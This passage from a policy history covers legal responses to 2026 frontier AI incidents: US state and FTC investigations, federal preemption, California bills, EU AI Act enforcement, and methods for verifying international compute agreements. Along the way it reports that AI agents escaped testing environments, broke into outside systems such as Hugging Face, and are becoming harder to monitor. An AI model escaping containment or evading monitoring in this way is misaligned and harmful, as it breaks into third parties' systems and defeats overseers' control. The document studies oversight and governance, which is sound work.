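State attorneys general could still investigate OpenAI despite the gap in SB 53. Alabama has no law like SB 53, but its attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served his own subpoena at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). EU officials also questioned the company.

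A subpoena is an order to hand over evidence, and a court can punish a company that disobeys it. Bonta could therefore ask the questions that METR and Redwood had agreed not to ask, such as what OpenAI's managers knew in May.

In November Bonta sued OpenAI, blaming the break-in on the company's lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). He has to prove his case in court, whereas the NRC could close Peach Bottom first and let the owner argue for reopening it. OpenAI can keep training and releasing models during the lawsuit unless a judge orders it to stop.

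The FTC is also using powers that predate AI. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) noted reports that the agency's inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Besides deceptive claims, the FTC can act against "unfair" practices, which cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by other benefits.

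Two earlier cases suggest how far this power might go. Hackers broke into the computers of the Wyndham hotel group three times between 2008 and 2010, and in 2015 an appeals court agreed that the FTC could treat weak security as unfair. The FTC might also treat a company's failure to contain its AI models as unfair. But in 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order telling LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain "reasonable" security, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to contain AI models "reasonably" could fail for the same reason. The FTC would need to specify precautions, which would mean deciding what counts as safe enough, a difficulty that the licensing proposals of 2023 also faced.

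### Washington against the states

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate rejected a ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, Trump signed an executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits against states and cuts to their federal broadband funding, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The order cannot override a state law. Only Congress, a court or a federal agency using powers granted by Congress can do that.

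The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, had meanwhile suggested that it might have such powers over AI. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general disputed this, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

Companies complain that they could face fifty different sets of rules. MultiState was tracking 1,071 state AI bills in the 2025 session (*California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, 2025). The three frontier safety laws, however, are deliberately similar, and SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on incident reports instead of its own.

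Some critics of state laws want federal regulation. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he would rather have a national AI safety institute with regulatory powers. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner put forward a federal AI bill in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. If Congress overrode the state laws before passing federal safety rules, developers would for a time have no safety law written for frontier AI.

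### California's December bills

On 7 December 2026 California legislators introduced four more AI bills. Bonta and his department are co-sponsoring two of them, AB 1 and SB 27. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) supports both in *RTFB* and describes their main provisions.

AB 1, by Bauer-Kahan, would rewrite SB 53. It would require frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside the company, so access would no longer depend on an invitation the company can withdraw. The bill also provides for emergency shutdowns and treats AI that can automate the development of better AI as a catastrophic risk. It would lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ calculations, which a cluster of 20,000 H100s could complete in about two weeks.

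SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would go beyond anything in the 2023 licensing proposals. It would cap the share of computing power a developer may spend on AI research, set a minimum for spending on safety and security, and make the developer wait before using a new model in that research. Officials could also limit how fast models improve or how capable they become.

A cap on the share of chips used for research would let larger companies do more research than smaller ones. Under a 20% cap, a company with a million chips could use 200,000 for research, while a rival with 100,000 chips could use only 20,000. The larger company could also legally expand its research by buying more chips. Limits on the models' abilities would avoid this problem, but officials would need reliable ways to measure those abilities.

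SB 13 appears to build on AB 1, and SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium. California has more power to enforce such a law than any other state, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there. But a company might move its research to Texas, Congress could override the law, and developers in Hangzhou could keep working.

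## 2024–2026: The European Union's AI Act and its first enforcement steps

The European Union controls what companies may offer to the roughly 450 million people in its market, though it cannot close a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes safety duties a condition of access to that market. The rules cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A developer based elsewhere must also appoint a representative in the EU (law firm chart, Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024), which gives the authorities a contact.

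Unlike in China, developers do not need approval before they release a model. They can release it when they think it meets the rules, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can later take it off the market. The Commission deals with the companies directly, much as it does with nuclear companies under the Euratom treaty.

Much of the Act concerns uses of AI. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and sets stricter rules for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications. National authorities enforce most of these rules. But only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*).

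### Which models and which duties

A general-purpose model is one that can do many tasks competently and that other companies can build into their own products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses a rough test, which a model meets if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are the most advanced models and any others with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below this threshold. According to the Commission, only a handful of companies currently develop models with systemic risk.

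Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under *Article 55* of the Act, a developer of a model with systemic risk must also:

- test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay";
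- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from hackers.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission that it is developing one. Developers who release a model under an open-source licence are exempt from some of the basic duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

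### The code of practice

The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but does not specify how, or how much risk is acceptable. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Until there is an official European standard, developers may use the code to show that they comply. A company that does not sign the code must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

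OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta still has to obey the Act but refused to sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework that defines the risks it will accept, then sends the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. The company must consider four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, large-scale manipulation of people, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

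This is similar to the Seoul commitments of 2024, and companies still choose their own risk limits. The code has no fines of its own, but the Commission can now demand evidence that a framework meets the Act's requirements and fine a company whose precautions fall short.

### From a question to a ban

The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Its officials prefer to start with informal technical discussions, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If those are not enough, the Commission can use formal powers under four articles of the Act.

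| Article | What the Commission can do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | A legal basis and a stated purpose, but no evidence of a breach |
| 92 | Test a model and request access to it | Inadequate information from earlier requests, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93 | Request safety measures, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | For measures against systemic risk, an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
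| 101 | Impose a fine | A finding that the company broke a rule intentionally or negligently |

Under Article 91, the Commission can request any information it needs to assess whether a company complies. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

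*Article 92* lets the AI Office examine the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Office can do this to check compliance if the company's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In the second case, it doesn't have to ask for documents first. Under the Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, up to everything the company's employees can see. The Commission can bring in independent experts and can make the company switch off logging that would let it see what the testers were trying.

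If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the company for measures to reduce it. If the company offers suitable measures during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The article sets no more specific standard of evidence for withdrawal, but EU courts would expect a withdrawal to be proportionate to the danger.

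*Article 101* lets the Commission fine a company for ignoring a request under these articles or breaking the Act's other rules on general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. In setting the amount, the Commission has to take account of commitments the company made under the code of practice.

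Before the Commission can fine a company, it must share its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply. The company can then ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, though the court can also increase it. Such cases can take years. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009, and Intel finally won in 2024.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The Commission needs only a "prima facie" finding, meaning that the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act. But none of the four articles mentions emergency bans, so a company might argue in court that the Commission had no right to create this power in an implementing regulation.

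### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

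dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by early October the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

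On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not fined either company or restricted any of their models.

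More than three months after its first requests, the Commission was still using the mildest of its formal powers, while California's attorney general had already sued OpenAI. But the Commission has to give companies time to answer, and OpenAI or Anthropic could more easily overturn a rushed decision in court.

### Tests and models inside the company

The incidents are an awkward first case because they happened during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the companies' tests.

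The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires companies to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, an exemption for models that have not reached the market would not cover it, though it might cover the company's unreleased model.

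A developer might also keep a finished model for its own staff. The Act's Recital 97 deals with models that a company builds into its own systems. According to the European Commission's summary in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), such a model may be exempt from the rules if the company uses it purely for internal work that is not essential to its services and does not affect people's rights. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

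That seems to cover the models that matter most, but it has two weaknesses. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals guide courts but don't bind them by themselves. Also, a system a company builds for its own use is "put into service" under the Act only if the company uses it in the EU. OpenAI could let researchers in San Francisco use an unreleased model for months and argue that it had no duties in Europe for it. A model that speeds up AI research could be very valuable to its developer even if it is never sold.

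### Thirty-six people and the companies' own word

Stan reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's powers took effect. That may be enough to read the answers of a handful of developers. Testing their models is much more work, and developers release new ones every few months. The Commission can hire outside experts, but it has to consider whether they had contracts with AI developers in the previous 12 months.

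The AI Office also has a channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints from businesses that build on a developer's model. These could bring in evidence that the developer would not volunteer.

National governments have been slow to name the authorities that enforce the rest of the Act. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states. The EU has also postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems that these authorities were due to enforce, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, have moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The delays leave people less protected from systems such as unfair recruitment tools, but they have little effect on frontier models, which national authorities do not supervise.

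Virkkunen says the Commission is ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This implies that the law is strong enough and only needs enforcing. But she does not think Europe can handle the problem alone, and she is also seeking international rules.

Her critics mostly want the Commission to do more with the law it already has. In November, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to develop ways to check claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market bans. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act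 through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. He wants the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The critics are right about how the system works now. A company reports that its model has crossed the computing threshold, chooses the risk limits in its framework, runs most of the tests and describes the results. Fines for misleading answers make lying riskier only if somebody can discover the lie. If an honest company's tests missed a dangerous ability, its answers would not reveal it.

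Virkkunen's legal position is stronger, because Article 92 lets officials examine a model themselves. They could repeat a developer's tests and compare the results with those it reported. The Commission has not announced any such evaluation, so nobody knows whether 36 people and their outside experts could find something that OpenAI or Anthropic had missed.

### What a 3% fine can deter

Suppose that a developer with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion can gain $500 million by skipping a risk assessment and releasing a model early. The largest possible fine is 3% of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion. In billions of dollars, the fine deters a company that weighs only costs and benefits if

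*d × s × 1.5 > 0.5*

As before, *d* is the chance of detection and *s* is the chance of a penalty after detection. Their product, *d × s*, has to exceed one third. If the AI Office detected half of such breaches, it would have to impose the maximum fine on more than two thirds of those it detected. If the usual fine were half the maximum, *d × s* would have to exceed two thirds.

This is a far bigger threat than California's maximum of $1 million per violation. But if early release were worth $2 billion to a company, even a guaranteed fine of $1.5 billion would not deter it.

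Losing the European market would usually cost more. Suppose the same developer makes $10 billion of its sales in the EU and keeps $5 billion of that after the costs of serving those customers. A one-year ban would then cost it $5 billion. If every detected offender got both the maximum fine and the ban, the total penalty would be $6.5 billion, and a combined chance of about 8% would be enough to deter the company.

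The Commission would probably impose bans much less often than fines, but even a small chance of a ban can make breaking the rule unprofitable. If the company expects a 20% chance of the maximum fine, its average loss is $300 million, less than the $500 million it gains by breaking the rule. Adding a 5% chance of a ban raises the average loss by $250 million to $550 million, which is more than the gain.

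A ban would also hurt European businesses that had built the model into their products, and they would lobby against it. The American government might do the same. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A developer that expects this pressure to work will put the chance of a ban close to zero.

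The fine is also weak against a company with little revenue. The maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with sales below €500 million. That helps with small firms, but a laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a very powerful model before it sold anything. It would still face a maximum fine of €15 million, and it would have no European sales to lose.

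### Leaving Europe

A developer that dislikes the rules can stop selling in the EU. With the invented figures above, leaving would cost $5 billion a year, so it would make sense only if complying cost more. Compliance could cost that much if, for example, the Commission demanded changes that delayed a new model worldwide.

Companies have responded to European regulators by changing their products or by withholding them. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. In 2024 Meta kept some new models out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, but continued to run its other services there. Such a partial withdrawal costs a company much less than leaving the EU, and Europeans lose access to a product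 that may have been safe.

When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the Chinese company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But anyone in Italy could still run DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, and neither an order to DeepSeek nor a recall under the AI Act could retrieve those copies.

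A developer's models could still reach European computers after it left the EU market. An agent that escaped from a test in California could break into a hospital's systems in Lyon even if its developer sold nothing in the EU. Prosecutors could still investigate the break-in as a crime, but the Commission would have no sales to restrict and would find it hard to collect a fine.

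## 2023–2026: How compliance with an international AI agreement could be checked

The European Commission can question OpenAI because the company wants to sell its models in Europe. Under an agreement between rival powers, each government would have to check developers over which it has no such leverage. No such agreement exists yet. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Two months earlier, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, has since recommended that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying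 an agreement.

### Four claims to check

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses a simple rule as a test case. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computing, and could not carry out such a run without monitoring. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law. "Nobody trained a large model in secret" is a statement about everything that every chip in a country did, and no inspector can check that directly. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break such rules into smaller parts. For Daley's rule, inspectors would have to confirm four claims:

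1. The country has no large collection of AI chips that the inspectors do not know about.
2. Records account for all the working time of the known chips.
3. The records are true, so the chips did the work that their operators declared.
4. The declared work kept to the rule.

Other rules would require checking different claims. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, gives the example of a claim that the model running on certain chips has passed agreed tests. The laws now in force rely mostly on developers' reports about themselves. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), such reports do not replace outside checks.

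*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026 by a group of Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), describes three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Roughly, the first relies on inspectors and interviewers, the second on re-running declared work, and the third on chip registers and power meters. The methods are at very different stages. The table draws mainly on Baker and colleagues and on Ansari (2026), who rated 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

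| Method | What it could show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | How many chips are there | Ready |
| Trade and production records | How many chips exist and who has them | Trade data ready, a full chip register close |
| Satellites and electricity meters | That a large data centre exists and is running | Ready, but imprecise |
| Sensors on power cables | Whether a chip is training a model | Tested on a small scale |
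| Sensors on network links | What data the chips exchange | Needs development |
| Re-running samples | Whether records are true | Tested for running models, needs research for training |
| Tamper-resistant meters in chips | How many calculations a chip has done | Years away |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Ready, but of uncertain effect |

### The size of a secret run

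Suppose that a chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly the top speed of an Nvidia H100, and that training keeps it at 40% of that speed. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the limit corresponds to

*10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days*

A developer with 100,000 chips would reach it in about 29 days, and one with 10,000 chips in about 289 days.

A country with a million such chips has 365 million chip-days a year, and one forbidden run would take only 0.8% of them. Inspectors who had accounted for 99% of the country's chip time could not rule it out. The IAEA has a similar problem at the large plutonium plant, where a 1% uncertainty amounts to enough plutonium for ten bombs. If the limit were 10²⁷ calculations, a forbidden run would take 8% of the chip time and be far easier to notice, but developers could lawfully train much larger models without declaring them.

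The chips also don't have to be in one place. In 2023 the Biden administration's AI order covered computing clusters that could do more than 10²⁰ calculations a second, which would take 100,000 of these chips. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors may have to watch much smaller sites, because groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could train a model together over a network. Twenty sites of that size would have 100,000 chips in total.

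### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because hidden buildings may be hard to spot and few companies can make the chips. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen plants that could make advanced chips in 2023. A chip register would work much like the IAEA's accounts for nuclear material. Manufacturers would report each chip's serial number and buyer, and owners would report sales and scrapped chips. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. They could also compare the totals with manufacturers' purchases of high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies produce.

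The accuracy of the accounts depends on the initial count of chips. Companies have already sold millions of AI chips without a register, and by one estimate 140,000 were smuggled into China in 2024. That many H100s could reach the limit in three weeks. The Chinese government could declare them, but American officials would have no reliable sales records to check its figure against. Chips that prove their location by answering timed signals would help, although most chips now in use would need new software or better protection for their secret keys.

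Satellites and electricity records provide a separate check. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, which requires a large power connection and cooling equipment. The slower run on 10,000 chips would draw 14 megawatts, no more than some factories use. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal a data centre's waste heat, but power use alone does not distinguish AI training from, say, climate modelling.

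Satellites can monitor a country without its permission, which most other methods require. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides ten methods into those that need little or no access and those that need the suspected country's approval or special rules for hardware.

### Watching the chips at work

An inspector standing beside a server can see that it is running but not what it is computing. Training and ordinary use leave different traces, though. During training, a model's chips run under heavy load for long periods and constantly exchange large amounts of data. When the model answers questions, the load rises and falls with demand. In research that Ansari cites, software identified AI training from these traces with 95% accuracy, but nobody was trying to hide anything.

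Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil around a chip's power supply to record the current flowing into the chip during 23.4 hours of idling, training and answering questions. A monitoring program was trained only on recordings of permitted work and raised an alarm at anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When forbidden training alternated with permitted work, the program detected all 188 episodes, half within three seconds.

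The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore alarms from single chips, since a large training run uses thousands at once, but nobody has yet shown how well this would work in a full data centre. The program also needs genuine examples of permitted work. When the operator secretly trained a model while providing those examples, the program could miss later training without any sign of a problem.

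Network sensors would record the data passing between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. A cruder option, suggested by Scher and Thiergart, is to let groups of, for example, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. A slow connection is enough for running a model, because a group that writes 100,000 words or word fragments a second sends out less than a megabyte of text a second. It would hinder ordinary large-scale training, in which groups also have to share updates to the model. One full update to a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, is two terabytes and would take 23 days to send at a megabyte a second. But developers are finding ways to train with much less communication. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections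 between continents.

Slow connections would suit a stricter rule, under which data centres could run approved models but not train any. Some researchers want to develop checks for that rule first. Lui (2026) warns against putting most of the effort into such checks in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is technically harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

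### Re-running samples of declared work

Inspectors can test whether an operator's records are true by repeating some of the work:

1. During training, the operator regularly saves a copy of the model and a list of the data it is using.
2. The operator gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the record, but it no longer matches if anyone changes the record later.
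3. Inspectors choose some periods at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust starts from the saved copy, repeats the declared work and compares the result with the next saved copy.

If false records covered 0.8% of the country's chip time, enough for the secret run above, inspectors who checked 400 equal periods would have a 1 − 0.992⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 96% chance of choosing at least one false record. With 50 periods, the chance would be 33%. These are the chances of detection only if repeating the work always exposes a false record. In practice, rounding differences between chips can make honest results disagree slightly, and an operator might design data or code to fool the test.

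A record can also give a job's correct result but hide spare computing time. If a job took eight hours and the operator reported ten, repeating it would confirm the result but might not reveal the two hours that could have been used for something else. Inspectors would have to know how quickly the job could have run, and Baker and colleagues list determining this as an open research problem.

Checking which model produced an answer is easier. *TOPLOC* describes a system that records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations. In tests, it detected every unauthorised change to the model, the user's prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. Another computer can check the fingerprints with a fraction of the computation used to produce the answer.

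A cryptographic proof goes further because the checker does not have to repeat the work or see the model. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the best method for producing such proofs at thousands of times slower than running the model. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves that a reply came from a particular model. According to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), it handled a model with 400 billion parameters at 110 words or word fragments a second on one H100. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help to verify limits on the pace of AI development. They would support the claim that an approved model gave certain answers, but they cannot rule out that nearby chips were training another model.

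Chips could also report their own activity. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts its calculations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and they have little protection against tampering by the chip's owner. Developing secure meters would take 18 months to four years, and replacing enough of the world's chips would take another four years. Adding a separate secure processor beside each chip might be quicker. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips.

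### Asking the people who work there

A defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and an exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. A secret training run would also involve people who could report it, including engineers, data-centre staff and managers. Suppose 50 people know about the run and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If only five people know, it falls to about 10%. If AI agents took over more of the research, fewer people would need to know, and the run would be easier to keep secret.

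Inspectors could interview staff in private and look for inconsistencies, and an agreement could offer whistleblowers protection and rewards. These methods need no new technology, but they work less well where a government can threaten an employee's family. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how effective these methods are.

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification: chip security features, network taps, sensors such as power meters, national intelligence agencies, interviews, and whistleblower programmes. A violator would have to evade all six. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, only one violation in 64 would escape. In practice more would escape, because the layers are not fully independent. For example, a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

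### Chips compared with plutonium

AI chips and bomb material are both scarce, and both come from expensive plants that few countries can build. In some ways, chips are easier to control. Inspectors can count them exactly, which they cannot do with plutonium in a large plant. A hidden stock of chips also becomes outdated within a few years, while plutonium stays usable much longer.

Unlike the IAEA's accounts, which cover the dangerous material itself, a chip register covers only the machines used to make a dangerous model. Once training is over, a developer can copy the model onto ordinary storage drives and send it anywhere. Inspectors could later find every chip and still miss the copies. Running a large model for many users still takes many chips, so a register would continue to limit what the model's owner could do with it.

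The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computing a model needs. If the requirement halved every year, a model that once took 10²⁶ calculations to train would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years. Negotiators would have to cut the limit to match, and a forbidden run would then take only 0.1% of the chip time in the example. A limit on single training runs may also miss some of the work developers do to improve a model after its main training or to train it on a stronger model's answers.

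A chip can switch from answering customers' questions to training a model with no change visible to a visitor, whereas converting plutonium metal into bomb parts requires a workshop and takes a prepared state at least a week. But the training itself takes time. If sensors detected a 29-day run on its second day, other governments would have almost four weeks to respond before the run reached the limit.

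### Checking without seeing the secrets

Inspections could reveal too much, because a model's weights are worth billions of dollars and some of the inspected chips may be used for military work. Coe and Vaynman argue that weapons inspections have the same problem.

Inspectors can check whether a model complies with a rule without seeing the model. According to an article in Lawfare, one side can run an agreed program on its private data, and the other can confirm that the right program ran on the right data while seeing only the result. For the sample rule, the result could be a yes or no on whether a training run exceeded 10²⁶ calculations. Some Nvidia chips already have a protected mode for this kind of work, but governments are far better equipped to break into a chip than most attackers companies plan for.

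Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sets out a working draft of a verification system for rival states that avoids relying on the chips' own security. Network taps collect evidence, and the operator commits to records before knowing which ones inspectors will choose. Computers with no outside connection then check random samples. The model weights can stay inside the sealed facility while the verdict is sent out.

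Each side would still have to trust the equipment. Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about hidden functions in its chips, and Americans would be just as wary of a Chinese network tap. Baker and colleagues suggest using open designs that both sides can inspect, and researching how to compare a scan of a finished device with its design. They also warn against monitoring equipment that can shut chips down, unless several parties have to approve each shutdown.

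Even a well-designed sensor may reveal more than negotiators intended. A power meter, for example, could show when a military laboratory was busiest. Daley argues that as AI gets better at analysing such data, it will help inspectors detect cheating but also let them infer things the agreement was supposed to keep private. A government might then withhold more data, leaving the other side less certain that it is complying.

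Researchers in both countries are at least interested in the same solution. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, written at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong (2026) argues for proofs that reveal neither a model's weights nor its data.

### How soon and how sure

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that governments do not have to wait for this technology, because the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the main AI companies. Scher and Thiergart agree that physical access can often replace technical tools. But auditors with that much access would see what both governments most want to protect, and Chatham House doubts that China could accept such access. The new tools matter mainly because they might let inspectors work with less access.

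Estimates of how long the tools will take to develop depend on the money and effort behind them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, concludes that with serious effort states could verify rules for data centres within a few years, even without speculative technology. Ansari is less hopeful, because the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed, and more countries may be making advanced chips by the time those mechanisms are ready. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with legal powers that let governments fill the gaps quickly once they want to.

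An agreement reached before then would have to be blunter. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, suggests that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed shut. Better tools would let them reopen for permitted work. Inspectors can easily confirm that a building is drawing no power, but a shutdown would also cut off businesses and people who use AI for harmless purposes.

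Whatever tools they have for checking compliance, governments must make a political judgment about how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that seismologists chose neither number. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each government had judged politically how much risk to accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections. Negotiators on AI might similarly cover the largest data centres and leave out the smaller sites where a secret run would be hardest to find.

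## 2023–2026: Proposals for an international AI authority

If inspectors found a secret training run, someone would have to decide how to respond. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and AI companies have proposed international bodies to make such decisions, often using the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model.

### Calls for an "IAEA for AI"

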